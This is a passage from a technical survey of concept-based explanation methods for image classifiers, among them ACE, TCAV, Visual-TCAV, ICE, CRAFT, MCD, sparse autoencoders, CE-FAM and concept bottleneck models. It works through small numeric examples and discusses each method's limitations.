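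5. Treat each remaining cluster as a set of concept images and compute its TCAV score.

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes in Inception-V3, another widely used classifier. For basketball, the jersey was the most important concept, ahead of the ball. They found jerseys in 48 of the 50 basketball training images they looked at.

They then tested the ranking on 1,000 new photographs. The five most important concepts alone restored about 80% of the original accuracy, and removing them made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. In another test, they pasted segments from a class's top four concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network assigned more than 80% of these collages to the right class, so the arrangement of the parts hardly mattered for those classes.

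People also found the clusters coherent. Thirty participants correctly picked the odd one out of six images 99% of the time for ACE's concepts, compared with 97% for hand-labelled concepts. They agreed less on names, with about 56% choosing the most common word or a synonym. ACE sometimes split what looked like one concept into several, such as calm, wavy and shiny sea.

### How padding can distort a concept

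An enlarged segment rarely fills the network's square input, so Ghorbani and colleagues filled the rest with a uniform grey that Inception-V3 treats as zero. The grey can still affect the activations, because the network's layers add biases even where the input is zero, and the border between the segment and the grey creates an edge that was not in the photograph.

The effect can arise at two stages. Clustering may group narrow segments by their outline, regardless of what they show. When TCAV trains its linear classifier, the grey may help separate the concept examples from the random examples if the random examples are whole photographs.

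Suppose a striped segment's content produces the activations (4, 1), a random photograph produces (1, 1), and grey padding adds 3 to the second neuron's activation. The padded striped segments then produce (4, 4), which differs from the random photographs by (3, 3), so the CAV points as much towards padding as towards stripes. If the random examples are padded segments too, they produce (1, 4), and the difference is (3, 0) because the padding cancels out.

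*ConEx* (2026) averages the activations of a concept's masked segments and subtracts the average for masked segments of other concepts. This fully cancels the effect of padding only if padding affects both groups equally, which is unlikely when one concept consists of small, thin pieces and another of large ones. *ConEx* also adapts its masking to the type of network to reduce noise from padding.

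Enlarging a patch can also cause errors, since magnified fur may look like a different texture. Ghorbani and colleagues note that their similarity measure works best with classifiers that tolerate changes in scale and proportions.

### Sensitivity is not contribution

A TCAV score shows how often a small step towards a concept would raise the logit, but not how much the concept contributed to it. Suppose the zebra logit is $10a_1 + 0.1a_2$, where the first neuron stands for stripes and the second for grass. Both concepts get a TCAV score of 1, although stripes have a hundred times the weight. In a photograph with activations (0, 5), the network detects no stripes, yet the logit's sensitivity to stripes is still 10.

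The opposite error occurs when a neuron's effect has levelled off. If the logit is the smaller of $a_1$ and 3, and $a_1$ is 5, a small change in $a_1$ does not change the logit. The gradient is therefore zero, although the whole logit of 3 comes from this neuron.

De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, whose final version appeared in 2026, combined CAVs with integrated gradients to measure contributions in a single image. Integrated gradients follow a straight path from a baseline, here a layer with all activations at zero, to the actual activations $\mathbf{a}$. Each activation receives its value multiplied by the average gradient along the path:

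$$IG_i = a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial h_{l,k}(\alpha \mathbf{a})}{\partial a_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example with the levelled-off effect, the gradient is 1 for the first three fifths of the path and 0 for the rest, so the neuron's attribution is 5 × 0.6 = 3. In general, these attributions add up to the difference between the image's logit and the baseline's.

Visual-TCAV keeps the positive attributions and scales them so that their sum is at most 1. It then weights each channel by the strength of its association with the concept, and counts only the positions where the concept appears. For example, suppose stripes appear everywhere in an image, and two channels have attributions of 0.5 and 0.3 and weights for "striped" of 1 and 0.2. The concept then receives 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.56. When a network labelled a picture of an ox "dalmatian", the method attributed more than half of the dalmatian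 logit to the concept "spotted".

De Santis and colleagues also tested both methods on networks for which the right answer was known, much as Kim and colleagues had done with captions. They trained networks on pictures of cucumbers, taxis and zebras, adding coloured tags to between 0% and 100% of the pictures, then measured accuracy on pictures with the wrong tag. A fall in accuracy meant that the network relied on the tags. Visual-TCAV's attributions followed the changes in accuracy closely for cucumbers. TCAV gave high scores to both tags and objects in every network trained with tags, so it could not show which mattered more.

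However, the attributions do not divide the logit among concepts. If "black and white" had the weights 1 and 0.5 in the example above, it would receive 0.65, and the two concepts together would exceed the 0.8 available. The method also discards negative attributions, so it can't show that a concept counted against a class. The network trained only on tagged pictures classified any image without a cucumber or taxi tag as a zebra. Visual-TCAV correctly gave the zebra tag almost no credit, but it couldn't show that the actual reason was the absence of the other tags, because no region of the image shows that absence.

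### Concepts without a straight boundary

TCAV assumes that a flat boundary can separate images with the concept from images without it. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives an example where this assumption fails. The network separates images of tigers, zebras, lions and cows well, but no flat boundary separates the images with stripes from those without.

Suppose the activations for four animal classes lie at the corners of a square, with tigers at (0, 0), zebras at (2, 2), lions at (0, 2) and cows at (2, 0). A straight line can separate any one class from the other three, but no straight line can separate the striped tigers and zebras from the plain lions and cows. The striped and plain animals also have the same average activation, (1, 1), so a CAV computed as the difference between the averages would be zero.

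A concept activation region can consist of several separate areas. Its definition relies on a kernel $\kappa$, a function that is large for nearby points and small for distant ones. The concept density at a point $\mathbf{h}$ is the average similarity to the $n$ concept examples $\mathbf{p}_i$ minus the average similarity to the $n$ counterexamples $\mathbf{q}_i$:

$$\rho(\mathbf{h}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \kappa(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{p}_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \kappa(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{q}_i)$$

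With $\kappa = e^{-d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance, and one example of each animal, the density is about 0.48 at the tiger's corner and −0.48 at the lion's. In practice, Crabbé and van der Schaar fit a support vector classifier with such a kernel, which needs fewer comparisons. This classifier recognised concepts in new examples more accurately than a linear one in networks for handwritten digits, heartbeats and bird species, especially in deep layers.

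TCAR, the replacement for the TCAV score, is the share of a class's images that fall inside the concept activation region. On the three datasets, its correlations with the share of images in which people had marked the concept were 1.00, 0.99 and 0.86, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV. This comparison favours TCAR, because TCAV does not try to measure how often a concept is present. Concept activation regions improve the detection of a concept, but they do not show whether the network uses it. TCAR does not use the class logit, so a network could represent stripes perfectly, ignore them in its decision, and still get a high score.

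### Generated concept images

Good example images are hard to collect in specialised fields. The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes TCAV as highly sensitive to the quality, number and diversity of its examples, and still largely confined to research. An image generator could instead produce examples from a short text.

*A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues, May 2026) compared CAVs from generated images with CAVs from real photographs in four networks. It covered 41 concepts, such as "striped", "leather" and "steeple". Three generators (Flux 1.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-Image-1) each produced 200 images per concept from fixed prompts.

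The average cosine similarities, on which 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones, were between 0.54 and 0.59, or an angle of about 55 degrees. Similarity varied widely between concepts, from 0.71 to 0.87 for "honeycombed" to 0.16 to 0.31 for "cast iron". CAVs from different samples of generated images resembled one another more than CAVs from different samples of photographs did, which suggests that the generated images were less varied.

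Replacing the real example images with generated ones changed a concept's Visual-TCAV attribution by about 0.04 on average. The attributions were often small, and editing the concept out of the classified photographs lowered them by only 0.031 on average with real examples and 0.013 to 0.016 with generated ones. The error from using generated examples was therefore about as large as the effect of removing the concept, as measured with real examples.

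Generated images are quick and cheap to make. A set took 5 to 10 minutes on a home graphics card, and all the GPT-Image-1 pictures, including the edited photographs, cost about $150. Generated images may be good enough for a first search for suspicious concepts, with real photographs used to check the concepts that matter.

### Naming regions automatically

Another way to save labour is to use real photographs and let a model name their parts. Fernández-Gutiérrez, Bello and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Low-cost concept-based localized explanations*, using four multimodal language models, which accept both images and text. They gave each model a photograph with a marked box and asked for a one-word label. The models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters and no additional training for the task. The boxes came from existing human annotations, so the study tested only the naming.

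These are the shares of correct names for the largest model, Qwen2.5-VL:

| Dataset | Choice of names | Whole objects | Parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-Part, everyday objects | Fixed list | 88.6% | 51.1% |
| LIP, people | Fixed list | 97.1% | 48.1% |
| ADE20K, varied scenes | Free answer, matched to about 3,000 names | 26.6% | 43.7% |

The object accuracies of 62% to 88% given in the study's summary hold only for PASCAL-Part. On LIP, object accuracy means little because "person" is the only object class. On ADE20K, even the best model was wrong about most objects. Concept explanations usually need parts, and the best model named only about half of them correctly.

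Fernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues did not use the labels to build CAVs. If someone did, the effect of the errors would depend on what the mislabelled pictures showed. If half of the pictures labelled "wheel" showed random other things, the vector from the random average to the concept average would be half as long but would keep its direction. If that half showed only headlights, the CAV would point towards a mixture of wheels and headlights, and a person would have to look through the pictures to notice.

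## How are concepts found by decomposing a network's activations?

ACE assigns each image segment to a single cluster and discards segments that don't fit any cluster. Later methods instead approximate each activation as a combination of a few recurring concepts. An image patch can then be partly "eye" and partly "fur", and the part of its activation that the concepts don't reconstruct can be measured as a residual.

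### Building activations from concepts

These methods put the activations in the rows of a table $A$, with one column per neuron. They look for a table $V$, whose rows are the concepts, and a table $U$, which gives the amount of each concept in each activation. With $R$ as the residual,

$$A = UV + R$$

Suppose a layer has three neurons, and three positions in a photograph have the activations (2, 0, 4), (1, 0, 2) and (0, 3, 0). The concepts (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 0) are enough to build all three:

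$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 4 \\ 1 & 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The residual is zero. The first and third neurons always respond together, in the ratio 1 to 2, so they form one concept. The second neuron alone forms the other.

The next step is to score each concept's effect on a class. Suppose the network averages the activations over the three positions and multiplies the result by the class weights (3, 1, −0.5). One unit of the first concept then adds 3 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 2 to the logit, and one unit of the second adds 1. The photograph contains an average of one unit of each concept per position, so the concepts contribute 2 and 1, for a logit of 3.

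*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) reduces several methods, including ACE, to these two steps of extraction and scoring. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, write the extraction step as a single problem, which is to make the squared residual as small as possible under some constraint. The choice of constraint changes which concepts come out of the three activations above:

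- k-means, which ACE uses, allows each activation exactly one concept, in the amount 1. With two clusters it merges the first two activations into their average, (1.5, 0, 3), and loses the difference between them.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) requires concepts at right angles and allows negative amounts. After subtracting the average activation, its first concept points along (3, −5, 6), which means "more of the first concept and less of the second".
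- Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) forbids negative numbers in both $U$ and $V$, and finds the two concepts in the table.
- Sparse autoencoders compute the amounts with a small network and allow only a few of them to differ from zero.

According to *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025), the activations that can be built by adding non-negative amounts of the concepts form a cone, with the concepts as its edges. In NMF the concepts are non-negative too, so the method needs non-negative activations. Layers that replace negative totals with zero produce these, but many vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and exchange information between them, do not. If an activation is (−1, 2, 0), non-negative concepts can rebuild the 2 but not the −1. A variant called semi-NMF avoids this problem by allowing negative values in the concepts and keeping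 only the amounts non-negative.

### ICE

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, replaced ACE's enlarged segments with the activations that a convolutional network already computes at each position. Their method, ICE, has four steps:

1. Run images of one class through the network and record the activations of the last convolutional layer. In ResNet50 each image has 7 × 7 positions and 2,048 channels, so 100 images give 4,900 rows.
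2. Apply NMF to these rows.
3. For a new image, keep the concepts and solve only for their amounts.
4. Multiply the amounts by the concepts to get activations back, pass these through the rest of the network, and compare the output with the original.

The last step makes the method "invertible". ACE has no equivalent, so its users cannot tell how much of a prediction the discarded segments contained. In ICE the loss has a term of its own. If the network only averages over positions and then applies class weights $\mathbf{w}$ and a bias $b$, the logit is

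$$\text{logit} = \bar{\mathbf{u}}V\mathbf{w} + \bar{\mathbf{r}}\mathbf{w} + b$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{u}}$ and $\bar{\mathbf{r}}$ are the average amounts and the average residual. The Naples group's GMLF also leaves part of the relevance in a residual, but does not return it to the user.

In this last layer, a concept's weight, $V\mathbf{w}$, is the same for every image. For earlier layers, ICE moves each activation slightly forwards and backwards along the concept's direction and averages the change in the logit. This effect can vary between images, so the average may not describe any of them well. Zhang and colleagues therefore prefer the last layer.

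In a comparison of NMF, PCA and k-means within the same framework, PCA reproduced the network's outputs best, with NMF close behind, but people recognised NMF's concepts more reliably than PCA's. Adding an eleventh concept leaves PCA's first ten unchanged, whereas NMF recalculates the whole set, so an "ear" concept in a set of ten may have no exact counterpart in a set of fifteen.

Several later papers use "ICE" to mean the PCA version, although Zhang and colleagues recommend NMF. So when ICE appears to do worse than another method, the comparison may have used the PCA version, which its designers had already rejected for explanations.

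### CRAFT

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) keeps NMF but changes its input and the steps that follow. It starts from the images that the network assigns to a class, correctly or not, because the aim is to explain the network rather than the labels. It takes random crops of these images and enlarges them to the input size. This avoids the grey padding that can distort ACE's concepts, and networks are often trained on such crops. CRAFT then averages each crop's activations over all positions and applies NMF to the averages.

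Fel and colleagues also argue that ICE ties concepts to locations, so that grass at the bottom of an image and grass at the top count as different concepts. This seems to conflict with ICE's formula, which gathers the activations from all positions before factorising them. Grass near the border might still produce somewhat different activations, but the factorisation has no information about position.

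CRAFT's main addition to the extraction step is recursion. In a network's later layers, activations of images from the same class become more alike, so distinct concepts can merge. When a concept seems to mix several others, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where it is strongest and applies NMF again to their activations at an earlier layer. A concept that mixes a dog's ears and muzzle in the last layer might then separate into two sub-concepts. The user no longer has to commit to one layer in advance, but still has to judge which concepts need splitting.

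To score concepts, CRAFT uses sensitivity analysis instead of the gradients in TCAV, which become noisier further from the output. It multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and records the output $Y$. If $M_i$ is the random multiplier for concept $i$ and $M_{\sim i}$ stands for all the others, the total Sobol index is

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

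The numerator is the average variation that remains when every multiplier except concept $i$'s is fixed. In the three-neuron example, the concepts contribute 2 and 1, so $Y = 2M_1 + M_2$. Variance grows with the square of a contribution, so the indices are 4/5 and 1/5.

The index also captures concepts that matter only together. If the output were $M_1M_2$, each concept would score 4/7, or about 0.57. The two indices sum to more than 1 because each includes the whole interaction, so they do not divide the class score into shares. They also have no sign, so with $Y = 2M_1 - 2M_2$, both concepts would score 0.5 even though the second lowers the class score.

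CRAFT shows where each concept occurs in a single photograph. This requires knowing how the amount of a concept changes with each pixel, but the amounts come from an optimisation procedure, so there is no formula to differentiate directly. CRAFT therefore uses implicit differentiation, which differentiates the conditions that any solution to the optimisation must satisfy. Standard heat-map methods can then explain the amount of a concept instead of the class score.

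In one example, ResNet50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". The two most influential concepts CRAFT found appeared to be dirt and the ski trousers that people wear while clearing snow. As with ACE, the researchers named the concepts by interpreting example crops.

The factorisation may not be unique. Suppose the only activations were (2, 1, 4) and (1, 2, 2). The concepts (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 0) can be combined to produce both exactly, but the two activations could also serve as the concepts themselves. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that finding the best NMF solution is computationally intractable and that their approximation may return different concepts. They report little variation between runs but don't guarantee this.

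### MACE

Factorisation treats concept extraction as a calculation on stored activations. Kumar, Sehgal and colleagues (2020), in *MACE*, train an extractor instead and attach it to the finished network, between the last convolutional layer and the first dense layer. It has four modules:

- The map generator adds up the channels with learned weights, separately for each concept, and sets negative results to zero. This produces a map of where the concept occurs.
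- The embedding generator turns each map into a list of 32 numbers that should not depend on the concept's position. Its training loss pulls together the lists for the same concept in different images and pushes apart the lists for different concepts.
- The relevance estimator gives each concept a positive or negative score, and learns to make the sum of the scores match the network's probability for the class.
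- The output generator uses the lists to imitate the output of the network's first dense layer. Its losses penalise differences from that output and from the final predictions.

Suppose three concepts have relevances of 2, 1 and −1. Their sum is 2, which the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns into a probability of 0.88. Kumar and colleagues show an image of a wolf for which the network's second choice was "fox". Only one fox concept, apparently the legs, had positive relevance, and most of the others counted against the class.

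The main experiment with MACE used a VGG-16 network fine-tuned on ten animal classes, with about 400 images each, and trained ten concepts per class. MACE needs the network's internal activations, despite the words "model agnostic" in its full title. Its relevance scores come from the estimator, a surrogate for the network's later layers. The imitation losses encourage the concepts to preserve the information the network uses, but the estimator could still weight those concepts differently than the network does.

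### MCD

ICE and CRAFT represent each concept as one direction in a layer's activation space. A wheel seen from the side and a wheel seen at an angle may activate the layer differently, and a one-direction method would then need either two concepts or one direction that fits both views poorly. In *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023) define a concept as a subspace, which contains every linear combination of several directions.

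MCD finds these subspaces with sparse subspace clustering, which writes each activation as a combination of as few other activations as possible. These usually come from the same subspace, so the method links each activation to the ones in its combination and then divides the resulting graph into clusters. PCA finds the main directions within each cluster, and a rule of thumb determines how many to keep. Unlike k-means, sparse subspace clustering can group a weak and a strong activation that point the same way but lie far apart.

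The concepts rarely span the whole activation space, so MCD adds their orthogonal complement as one more concept. If the concepts are linearly independent, each activation can be written in exactly one way as a sum of parts, one from each concept. In the last layer, the dot product of each part with the class weights gives that concept's relevance, and the relevances add up to the logit minus the bias.

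Take the concepts (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 0) again, as the simplest case with one direction each. Their complement is the direction (2, 0, −1). A new activation (3, 3, 1) splits into

$$(3, 3, 1) = (1, 0, 2) + (0, 3, 0) + (2, 0, -1)$$

With the class weights (3, 1, −0.5), the three parts contribute 2, 3 and 6.5, which add up to the logit of 11.5. More than half of the logit comes from the complement. Vielhaben and colleagues call this sum a completeness relation. It holds for any concepts, good or bad, because the complement contains whatever the concepts leave out.

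Their completeness score is more informative. It measures how much of the class weights lies within the concepts:

$$\eta = 1 - \frac{\lVert \mathbf{w}^{\perp} \rVert^2}{\lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert^2}$$

where $\mathbf{w}^{\perp}$ is the part of $\mathbf{w}$ in the complement. In the example, $\eta$ is only about 0.18, although the same two concepts rebuilt the first three activations perfectly. Those activations never varied in the direction (2, 0, −1), so no factorisation of them could have revealed how strongly the classifier responds to it.

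The score can also be used to set the number of concepts. On ten ImageNet classes, MCD reached $\eta = 0.5$ with 4.8 concepts per class on average, while PCA needed 146.7. Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that MCD is far more concise, but each MCD concept had 44.2 dimensions on average, so a typical explanation used about 210 directions in total, more than PCA used. The reader has fewer concepts to look at, but each can contain much more variety.

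Their example images suggest that the grouping is still worthwhile. For a golden retriever, MCD separated the head from the fur, whereas methods that required concepts to be at right angles did not. There is no reason to expect a network to store related parts at right angles. MCD also works when activations are negative, and Vielhaben and colleagues applied it to Swin, a vision transformer. Swin averages over positions before its final linear layer, and the exact relevances depend on that structure.

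### HU-MCD

MCD works on the coarse grid of the last layer, so its heat maps look blocky and may not follow an object's edges. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) combines MCD's subspaces with regions from Segment Anything (SAM). The resulting method, HU-MCD, outlines regions in 400 images per class, keeps those that cover at least 1% of the image, and clusters their activations.

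The network must process each region without its surroundings, and ACE's padding caused problems at this step. HU-MCD passes a mask through the layers together with the image, and each layer ignores values that come only from hidden pixels. Near the region's border, the masking technique fills the gap with averages of visible neighbours. This fill could erase the shape of a tightly outlined tyre, so HU-MCD starts masking only after the first layer, which leaves a thin strip around the region visible to the network. If a region covers more than a quarter of the image, HU-MCD shrinks it so that a mask of the background does not reveal the outline of the object in front.

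The number of clusters equals the average number of regions per image. This removes one arbitrary setting but assumes that a class has about as many recurring concepts as a typical image has regions. A class whose images show either a beach or a city street might need more clusters.

One concept for the class "tailed frog" showed human hands, presumably because people often hold frogs for the camera. Such a concept is easy to spot when SAM outlines the hand. Grobrügge and colleagues found that people understood HU-MCD's concepts better than MCD's, but segmentation errors can still produce incoherent clusters. The concepts also no longer depend only on the network, because SAM determines which image regions can be grouped.

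### Sparse autoencoders

All the methods so far describe a layer with a modest number of concepts. If superposition is common, a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, and a short list will merge many of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses a dictionary larger than the layer but only a few entries for each activation. An encoder computes the amounts $\mathbf{z}$ from the activation $\mathbf{a}$ in one step, and training minimises

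$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{a} - (\mathbf{z}V + \mathbf{b}) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|, \qquad \mathbf{z} = \sigma(\mathbf{a}W + \mathbf{c})$$

Training adjusts the dictionary $V$, the encoder's weights $W$ and the constants $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{c}$, while $\sigma$ is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the first term of the loss stops the encoder from producing labels that do not preserve the activation, and the second stops it from using many small amounts for every example.

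Suppose a dictionary has the entries (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). The first two entries can rebuild it with the amounts 3 and 4, or the third can alone with the amount 5. Both have zero error, but with $\lambda = 0.1$ the losses are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favours the single entry. The penalty also shrinks amounts slightly, so with the third entry alone, the loss is lowest at 4.95 instead of 5. A TopK SAE avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $K$ largest amounts, while a JumpReLU SAE sets amounts below a learned threshold to zero.

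*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) sets out the usual assumptions: there are more concepts than neurons, few are present at once, and they combine linearly. SAEs can handle negative activations because their dictionary entries may contain negative numbers, so they suit vision transformers, whose activations can be negative. Like other neural networks, SAEs also train in small batches, so they can learn from a whole dataset instead of one class. In Fel and colleagues' experiments with the vision model DINOv2, each pass through ImageNet's 1.28 million images supplied over 250 million activations.

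An SAE performs only the extraction step. To learn whether an entry affects the class "rabbit", a user has to add a scoring method such as gradients or Sobol indices.

### Why SAE dictionaries differ between runs

Fel and colleagues trained the same SAE on the same data four times, changing only the random starting values. They then paired the entries of two dictionaries so that the average similarity was as high as possible:

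$$\text{Stability}(V, V') = \max_{\pi} \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}'_{\pi(i)}$$

Here $m$ is the number of entries, each of length 1, and $\pi$ is a way of pairing them. Identical dictionaries score 1. On DINOv2, with 2,000 concepts, a TopK SAE scored 0.542 and semi-NMF 0.925, although the SAE rebuilt the activations much better.

The researchers take a score near 0.5 as a sign that roughly half the concepts survive a rerun and the rest are new. But the average would also be about 0.5 if every concept had turned by 60 degrees, so it can't be used to count how many survived. Their rabbit example is more direct evidence that a concept can fail to recur, which a user who ran the analysis only once would not know. The second most important concept for the class in one run had no good counterpart in another, where the closest match scored 0.58.

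Part of the reason is that very different dictionaries can rebuild the same activations about equally well. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) shows theoretically that different runs are likely to produce different dictionaries. Similar concepts make this worse. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested methods on artificial activations built from 1,024 known directions. All the methods did well when the directions were independent, but when the directions were very similar, more than 95% of the dictionary could go unused. In photographs, the ears of different dog breeds might be similar in this way.

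Archetypal SAE restricts where dictionary entries can lie. Each entry must be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. From the activations (2, 0, 4) and (0, 3, 0) it could form (1, 1.5, 2) but not (2, −3, 4). Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations is impractical, so Fel and colleagues first reduce them to 32,000 k-means centres, in a table $C$. The relaxed version, RA-SAE, then allows small departures $\Lambda$:

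$$V = BC + \Lambda, \qquad \lVert \Lambda \rVert_2^2 \le \delta$$

The rows of $B$ contain the weights, and $\delta$ limits the departures. RA-SAE scored 0.927 for stability and reconstructed activations about as well as the TopK SAE. Its 16,000 concepts for DINOv2 included shadows of dogs, edges of petals, and a concept that responded to barbers but not to their customers.

Fel and colleagues also tested whether the methods recover known concepts. They made collages of four objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and checked whether some dictionary entry indicated when each object was present. Standard SAEs had average accuracies of 0.80 to 0.83, and the archetypal versions 0.94 to 0.96. The lower scores are worse than they look because, with a set of 20 objects, an entry that never responds would be right 80% of the time.

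*Ablating Archetypes* (2026) disputes the stability result, attributing it to the dictionary's starting point and the way stability is measured. If dictionary entries stay near the average activation, they resemble one another and will seem to match whatever training does. For example, (10, 11) and (11, 10) have a similarity of 0.995, although a different neuron is stronger in each. The pseudocode in *Archetypal SAE* supports the first explanation, because it starts each dictionary entry at one of the fixed centres. Runs with the same centres therefore start with the same dictionary. The objection doesn't explain the better results on collages, which don't depend on comparing runs.

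Other remedies do not constrain the dictionary. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the encoder's single step with a separate optimisation for each activation, much as CRAFT solves for the amount of each concept in a new image. Across four vision and language settings, this made dictionaries 17.6% more consistent between runs than the average of six SAE methods, and the amounts 35.9% more consistent.

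### CE-FAM

SAEs produce concepts without names. Other methods use CLIP, a model trained on images and text, to find a word for each of a network's channels. This fails if no single channel represents the concept. Suppose channel 1 responds to both fish and water, with values 4, 4 and 0 at three positions, while channel 2 responds only to water, with values 0, 4 and 0. Neither channel isolates the fish, but subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 does, giving 4, 0 and 0.

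*CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) learns such combinations. It averages each activation map in every layer, joins the averages into one list, and trains a small branch network to turn the list into CLIP's embedding of the same image. Comparing the result with CLIP's embedding of a phrase such as "a photo of hair" gives a score for that concept. CE-FAM then adds up the maps, weighting each channel by the gradient of this score, which measures how much the channel matters.

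The researchers tested the regions on photographs with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. A region counted as a hit if its agreement with the outline was more than halfway between that of a random region and a perfect one. These are the shares of hits:

| Classifier | CLIP-Dissect (single channels) | WWW (single channels) | CE-FAM (combined channels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.662 | 0.674 | 0.744 |
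| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 0.045 | 0.038 | 0.783 |

Combining channels helped a little in ResNet50 and much more in the transformer. A likely reason is that ResNet50 sets negative values to zero in each channel separately, which makes single channels more likely to have a meaning of their own. The output of a transformer block has no such step, so concepts can lie in any direction. The gap is also large because the single-channel methods find no channel for some concepts, and these count as misses. Where WWW did assign a channel in the transformer, the average agreement was moderate, at 0.448 on a scale from 0 (random) to 1 (perfect).

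The test used whole objects as concepts. With a broader vocabulary of objects, parts, colours and materials, CE-FAM's share of hits in the transformer fell to 0.193, compared with less than 0.02 for the other two methods.

CE-FAM measures a concept's contribution to a class by replacing the channels most important to the concept with the layer's average and recording how far the class probability falls. In one example, ResNet50 mistook an indigo bunting for a goldfinch, and "yellow" had a strongly negative contribution to "indigo bunting". When Kuroki and Yamasaki masked the yellow regions, the network classified the image correctly. Because the score is based on probabilities, it could not show on its own whether yellow had lowered the bunting's logit or raised the goldfinch's.

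CE-FAM also inherits CLIP's weaknesses, including a tendency to miss fine details next to a prominent object. The branch network learns concepts that can be read from the activations, which may include some that the classifier does not use.

### Scope and number of concepts

ICE, CRAFT and MACE find concepts class by class, so a wheel in "beach wagon" and a wheel in "police van" come from separate runs or modules, and nothing ensures that they are the same concept. A single dictionary for the whole dataset avoids this problem, but it contains thousands of entries that are irrelevant to the class being explained.

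Most methods also need the number of concepts in advance. Too few will merge an ear and an eye into one concept, and too many will split one ear into several. ICE's inversion lets a user set a target for how well the concepts must reproduce the network's predictions, then choose the smallest number that meets it. MCD's completeness score serves the same purpose.

| Method | What represents a concept | Main assumptions | Scope | Number of concepts |
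|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | One non-negative direction | Non-negative activations; exact weights need a linear final stage | One class | Chosen in advance; 5 to 50 tested |
| CRAFT | One non-negative direction, with possible sub-concepts | Non-negative activations; the network handles crops well | One predicted class | Chosen in advance, often 25 |
| MACE | A learned channel combination and a list of 32 numbers | The attached modules imitate the network well | One class at a time, trained jointly | Chosen in advance; 10 per class |
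| MCD | A subspace | Linear structure; exact relevances need a linear final stage | One class or a whole dataset | Follows from a completeness target |
| HU-MCD | A subspace found from image regions | As MCD, plus good SAM regions and a convolutional network | One class or a whole dataset | Average number of regions per image |
| Sparse autoencoder | One dictionary direction | Few concepts present at once, combined linearly | Usually a whole dataset | Chosen in advance, often thousands |
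| Archetypal SAE | A direction in or near the range of real activations | As SAE, plus representative k-means centres | Usually a whole dataset | Chosen in advance, up to 32,000 tested |
| CE-FAM | A weighted combination of channels for a named concept | CLIP or a similar model recognises the concept | A whole dataset | Length of the user's list of names |

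## What changes when the concepts are built into the classifier?

The concept methods of the last two sections explain a finished network, so they have to estimate how much each concept matters to it. A classifier can instead compute concept values first and choose the class from those values alone. Koh and colleagues introduced this design in 2020 as the concept bottleneck model:

$$\mathbf{x} \;\xrightarrow{\;g\;}\; \mathbf{c} \;\xrightarrow{\;h\;}\; y, \qquad y = h(g(\mathbf{x}))$$

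The function $g$ turns the image $\mathbf{x}$ into a list of concept values $\mathbf{c}$, and $h$, often a single linear layer, turns these into class scores. Suppose "yellow belly" has the value 0.9 and a weight of 3 for "goldfinch", while "black crown" has the value 0.1 and a weight of 2. The goldfinch score is 2.7 + 0.2 = 2.9, and the two terms are the explanation. A person can also correct a concept value. If the crown is plainly black, changing 0.1 to 1 raises the score to 4.7.

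The original design needs training images with a label for every concept, which few datasets have. Three later designs do without such labels.

### Prototypes from several layers

Wang, Wang and Chiu (2024), in *MCPNet*, object that most classifiers with built-in concepts take them from the last layer only. Those concepts tend to be objects and their parts, while the colours and textures that earlier layers detect stay hidden. MCPNet therefore takes concepts from four layers:

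1. Split each layer's channels into groups of 32, which gives 120 groups in ResNet50.
2. For each group, use a weighted PCA over the training images to find the main direction of its activations. This direction is the concept's prototype.
3. For a new image, measure how closely the activations at each position point along the prototype, and keep the highest value.
4. Compare the resulting distribution of concept responses with the average distribution for each class, and choose the closest class.

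The classifier has no final linear layer. One training loss makes the groups within a layer differ from each other, and a second pulls images of the same class together. The distance in step 4 is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions.

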